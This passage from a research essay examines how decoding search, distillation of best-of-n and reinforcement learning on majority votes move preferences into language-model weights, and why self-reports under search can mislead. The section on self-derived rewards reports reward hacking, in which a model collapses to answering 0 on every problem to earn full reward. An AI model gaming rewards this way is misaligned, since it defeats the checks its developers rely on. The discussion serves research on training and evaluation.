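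### Search over self-reports

A brief literature search found no study that applies beam search to models' reports about themselves. The search did not cover best-of-n or voting. *Impact of Decoding Methods on Human Alignment of Conversational LLMs* (2024) tested beam search with two to eight beams on chat models, but it measured alignment with people, not the accuracy or frequency of self-reports.

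One reason to expect search to affect reports of experience is that, in the examples Berg and colleagues print, denials use stock phrases such as "As an AI language model, I do not have direct subjective experience", while affirmations vary widely. Suppose, as in the earlier example with twelve texts, that a model affirms an experience with probability 0.6 in one of ten equally likely wordings, and denies it with probability 0.4, nearly always in the same words. Beam search with a width of two would always return the denial, while a vote of five samples would affirm an experience 68% of the time. A developer who saw only one of these outputs could be wrong about what the model usually reports.

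To test this on a model with downloadable weights, researchers could draw a thousand answers to one question, measure the share that say yes, and compare it with what beam search, voting and likelihood ranking return. They would again have to control for answer length.

Researchers could rank a model's answers about its own behaviour by an outside score. If a model abandons 30% of its correct answers under pressure, a program can rank reports higher the closer they are to 30%, and more search should then make the self-report more accurate. There is no agreed measurement of experience against which to score reports of it, so a search over those reports would have to rank them by the likelihood the model assigns them, agreement among its samples, or ratings from a judge or reward model.

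## Evidence from training and deployment that search moves into the weights

Switching off a search program that runs on top of a model won't stop the search if the network has learned to do something similar while computing the next word. In 2020, Maxwell argued that GPT-style training encourages this. In Maxwell's example, a new couplet in a poem about cheese begins "Cheddar is". The most likely next word is "orange", which is hard to rhyme, but a beam search over the whole couplet would find more good endings after "marigold". If the poem in the training data does continue with "marigold", a network that evaluates possible endings predicts that word better, and gradient descent moves the weights towards the computation that made the better prediction. Maxwell worried that a network that learned to look ahead in poems or chess games might reuse the ability to make plans elsewhere.

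Several commenters were sceptical. Beam search had worked well for translation but had made open-ended text from such models worse, mainly by causing repetition. One commenter said that predictions of text, like weather forecasts, quickly get worse with distance. People write to tell readers things they couldn't have guessed, so even a perfect beam search inside the network would be of little use. Others pointed out that a predictor with the right next-word probabilities gains nothing from lookahead, since those probabilities already reflect everything that could follow. Maxwell replied that this is true only of a perfect predictor, and a network in training is far from perfect.

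A network may compute where a sentence is heading only to give the next word its correct probability. That would not favour "hematite" in the solar-cell story, so evidence of planning is not yet evidence of a bias toward predictable text.

### Planning a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic. They broke the model's activations down into features, patterns that each respond to one concept. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model started that second line.

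The researchers then suppressed those features and added one for "green". Jacopin (2026) recounts in *Planning or Improvisation?* that this changed the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The earlier words also changed to lead up to the new ending. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

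The model wrote the "rabbit" line by taking the most likely token at each step. The decoder didn't compare possible lines, so the lookahead happened inside the network.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on the newer Claude Opus 4.6 with a different method. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The description of the activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activation from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The change worked only about half the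 time, and some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat".

Open models show less planning of this kind. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced the activation at the line break with one from a poem that had a different rhyme. This moved the second line to the new rhyme in up to 63% of samples in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though a simple classifier could read information about the coming rhyme from the same activations. Those two models relied on the last word of the first line instead. Ma and Rui report that *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) had found the same in most open models with up to 30 billion parameters.

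Jacopin tried the replacement on smaller models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. It changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Because the models were far smaller, Jacopin thinks this limits where the Anthropic result applies but doesn't refute it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for planning over a shorter distance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". Qwen3 models with up to 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. When they switched off the features for the planned noun, the models chose "an" correctly less often. Multiplying those features by five corrected many of the models' errors.

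Hanna and Ameisen could change the larger models' final rhyme in a couplet about 40% of the time by altering features at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme didn't suit it any better than the original words did, so the models were carrying the rhyme forward without fitting the rest of the line to it.

Results on ordinary prose partly support the commenter who compared text to the weather. Ma and Rui trained classifiers to predict a model's later tokens from its current activations. Eight tokens ahead, the classifiers did no better than guessing from word frequencies, though a simple classifier could miss information stored in a more complicated form. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that when models produce a series of random values, their activations quickly become less predictive of tokens further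 ahead. The activations became much more predictive as more of the model's own output accumulated in the context, eventually explaining nearly 80% of the variation in later tokens for a Llama model and almost all of it for a Qwen model. A model can evidently settle into a pattern set by its own earlier text without any search by the decoder.

These experiments show that some large models look ahead under greedy decoding or plain sampling, mostly over a phrase or a line of verse. None of them tested whether a network assigns extra probability to an answer because the text after it is predictable.

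Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage more planning than pretraining, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still continues from the correct "an" in the training text.

### Distilling best-of-n

Developers can also put the results of a search into the weights deliberately, by collecting the search's outputs and training the model to produce them directly. This is called distillation. Talwar and colleagues' models, fine-tuned to match the power distribution, are one example. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) distilled best-of-n, so that one sample from the trained model could replace choosing among n drafts. They tested the method on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models.

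Repeating the process compounds the effect. If a random draft scores no higher than some text with probability F, the best of n drafts does so with probability F<sup>n</sup>. A model that has learned this perfectly produces drafts with the new distribution, and the best of n of those scores no higher with probability

$$\left(F^{\,n}\right)^{n} = F^{\,n^2}.$$

If the ranking stays the same, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to best-of-16, and ten rounds to best-of-1,048,576. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) likewise notes that one round makes a model only as good as best-of-n of the original, and that further rounds can improve on that.

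Distillation weakens the limit on how far best-of-n can move a model. A single search makes any text at most n times as likely as it is under the current weights, and distillation changes those weights. If the original model produces a string once in 10,000 tries and the scorer ranks it above everything else, plain sampling returns that string 1% of the time after one perfect round of distilling best-of-100, and 63% of the time after two.

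Real distillation is less exact. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers drew 16 answers per problem from Gemma 2B on a set of competition mathematics problems and trained the model on the best one. When they used best-of-n on both the original and the trained model, the trained model did better, but it did worse than a model trained specifically for use with best-of-n. The weights of this last model are adjusted to suit a search that the developer still plans to run, so they depend on the decoder the developer expects to use.

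Moving the search into the weights doesn't remove overoptimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares changing the output probabilities, as training would, with leaving them fixed and using best-of-n. The comparison is a calculation with five possible outputs and no language model. The scorer overrates two rare, bad outputs, and average true quality starts at 0.309. Changing the probabilities raised it to 0.666 before it fell to 0.398, while best-of-n raised it to 0.680 before it fell towards 0.100. However, training can make the error persist after the search ends, because every later sample comes from the changed probabilities.

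### Reinforcement learning as sharpening

Much of the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning resembles a search guided by an external score. The model generates several answers to a problem, a program grades them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. In the ideal case, with a penalty for moving away from the starting weights, the probabilities of all correct answers rise by the same factor. For example, one correct answer might start with a probability of 30% and another with 10%, while wrong answers share the other 60%. If training multiplies the odds of each correct answer relative to the wrong ones by nine, the probabilities become 64%, 21% and 14%. The model is then correct far more often, but the first correct answer is still three times as likely as the second.

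Actual training often narrows the range of answers further. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter coding model let it solve more tasks within a few attempts, but made its outputs less varied and more confident. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies a related method, which trains a model to imitate what it would write if it had seen an example solution. The paper proves that even the ideal result of this method can widen the gap in probability between two equally correct answers. The more common answer then crowds out the other, although no one has judged it better.

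In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) measured how much of this training's benefit resembles what a vote could already achieve. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same mathematics problems, with 256 problems per step and 16 answers to each. One run rewarded answers that matched the answer key, and the other rewarded answers that matched the most common of the 16. The table gives the gain on MATH500 after 20 steps, in percentage points.

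| Reward used in training | Gain for a single sample | Gain for a vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 26.2 | 9.9 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 2.6 |

Majority voting's lead over a single sample shrank by about 16 points when the training rewards came from the answer key, and by 21 points when they came from the majority vote. After training, a single sample provided much of the gain that had previously required voting, so a later test of voting on the trained weights would find a smaller effect.

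The gains for the vote of 64 are harder to explain as sharpening. A vote that large usually returns the model's most common answer already, so making that answer more common should barely help. To improve the vote, training has to change which answer is most common. Training with the answer key did this much more than training with the majority vote. The final accuracy of the vote of 64 was 84.5% with the answer key and 77.2% with the majority vote.

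### Training on the model's own votes

Training a model on its own majority votes is the most direct way to build self-confirmation into the weights, because it uses no outside information about the answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes a version that recalculates the votes as the model changes.

In the earlier example, the right answer has 35% of the samples and one wrong answer has 45%. The right answer wins a vote of 25 samples about 29% of the time. If training made single samples follow the same distribution as the vote's results, the right answer would win the next vote of 25 only about 1% of the time. Two votes of 25 with training in between would reduce the right answer's chance of winning about as much as one vote of 401 samples. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, in a simple model of this process, the probability of the most likely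 answer goes to 1 whether or not it is correct.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on its own majority votes on 2025 AIME problems, which were so hard for it that almost none of the most common answers were correct. The share of samples that gave the most common answer rose throughout training, approaching 100%, while accuracy fell to zero. In another test, drawing more samples per problem made training steadier, but that doesn't guarantee that the majority vote is correct.

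In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) note that long training on rewards from the model itself can lead to reward hacking and a collapse in performance. In the extreme case, a model could answer 0 to every problem. All its samples would then agree, so each would receive the full reward.

Wilson and colleagues' result shows that the simple account is incomplete. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH500, the original model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 steps of training on votes on other problems, the majority answer was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as new samples alone would have corrected. No vote using the original weights, however large, would have reliably corrected them.

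The proposed explanation is that all the problems in a batch change the same weights. A problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong labels on different problems are unrelated, their effects on the weights mostly cancel out, while the correct labels push the weights in a shared direction. The combined update made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 training problems where the majority answer was wrong.

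To test this, Wilson and colleagues corrupted the rewards for a smaller model. Reversing 20% of them at random did not change the direction of the expected update. Reversing 20% according to response length, which made the errors systematic, lowered the update's similarity to the one from the true rewards to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed 31% this way, the similarity was −0.13, and the model would have begun to learn the wrong thing.

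Training on votes is therefore most dangerous when a model makes the same kind of mistake on many problems, such as answering 0 to everything, or goes over the same wrong answers many times. The number of problems alone doesn't determine the risk, since *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that small training sets can prevent collapse. It also reports that when rewards come from the model itself, early gains are commonly followed by collapse. The run that Wilson and colleagues analysed showed signs of trouble even though it lasted only 20 steps. The share of samples that agreed with the vote was 9 points higher than the share that were right at the start, and 15 points higher by the end. In the run with the answer key, the gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

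The starting weights also matter. Rahman and colleagues found that models with a lot of relevant pretraining could improve on rewards derived from their own outputs, while others quickly reached a high reward but learned little that carried over to new problems. The researchers could predict success from whether a model's reasoning steps supported its answers, but not from the variety of its outputs. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving more weight to votes that pass a tool check, because wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

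### What users of deployed models can measure

Users who can't set the temperature, as with the Claude models that OpenRouter lists, can still ask repeatedly and choose among the replies, but this isn't enough to tell whether a provider runs a search before replying. Suppose two products answer the same question with A or B. The first has weights that give A a probability of 60%, but it draws five hidden answers and returns the majority choice. The second has weights that give A a probability of 68% and draws one answer. Both return A 68% of the time, so a user who asks a thousand times, or holds a vote among the replies, gets the same results from both. The time or cost of a reply might give a hint, but a slow reply could also come from one long chain of reasoning.

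When researchers measure how often such a product gives self-confirming answers, the rate describes the whole system. They can attribute it to the weights or to a search only if the provider discloses how it chooses a reply or gives someone access to the model's probabilities.

### Where the line falls

For any one set of weights, the effects of the weights can be separated exactly from the effects of search, because the base distribution doesn't depend on the decoder. But comparing decoders can't show how that distribution arose. The twelve-text example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a developer repeatedly trains the model to match its own best-of-4 outputs, ranked by likelihood, and the model learns them perfectly.

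| Rounds of training | B under plain sampling | B under best-of-4 | Increase from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 83% | 43 points |
| 1 | 83% | 99.9% | 17 points |
| 2 | 99.9% | 100% | 0.1 points |

A researcher who received only the last model would find that search makes almost no difference and would attribute the preference for B to the weights. The preference is in those weights, but it originally came from search. The researcher would need the weights from before the training to discover this. Even a base model may already be affected by search, because its pretraining data can include text that earlier systems selected by search.

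Training can also put independent evidence into a self-score. Suppose the developer instead trains on best-of-4 outputs chosen by a program that checks answers and accepts only A. Plain sampling then returns A 97% of the time. Each of A's ten texts now has a probability of nearly 10%, while B's usual text has about 2%, so a search for the most probable text switches from B to A. The decoder still uses only the model's own likelihood, but it picks A because a program checked the answers used in training. Whether an answer chosen by likelihood is self-confirming therefore depends partly on which scorers the developer used in training, and that information is not in the decoder's code.
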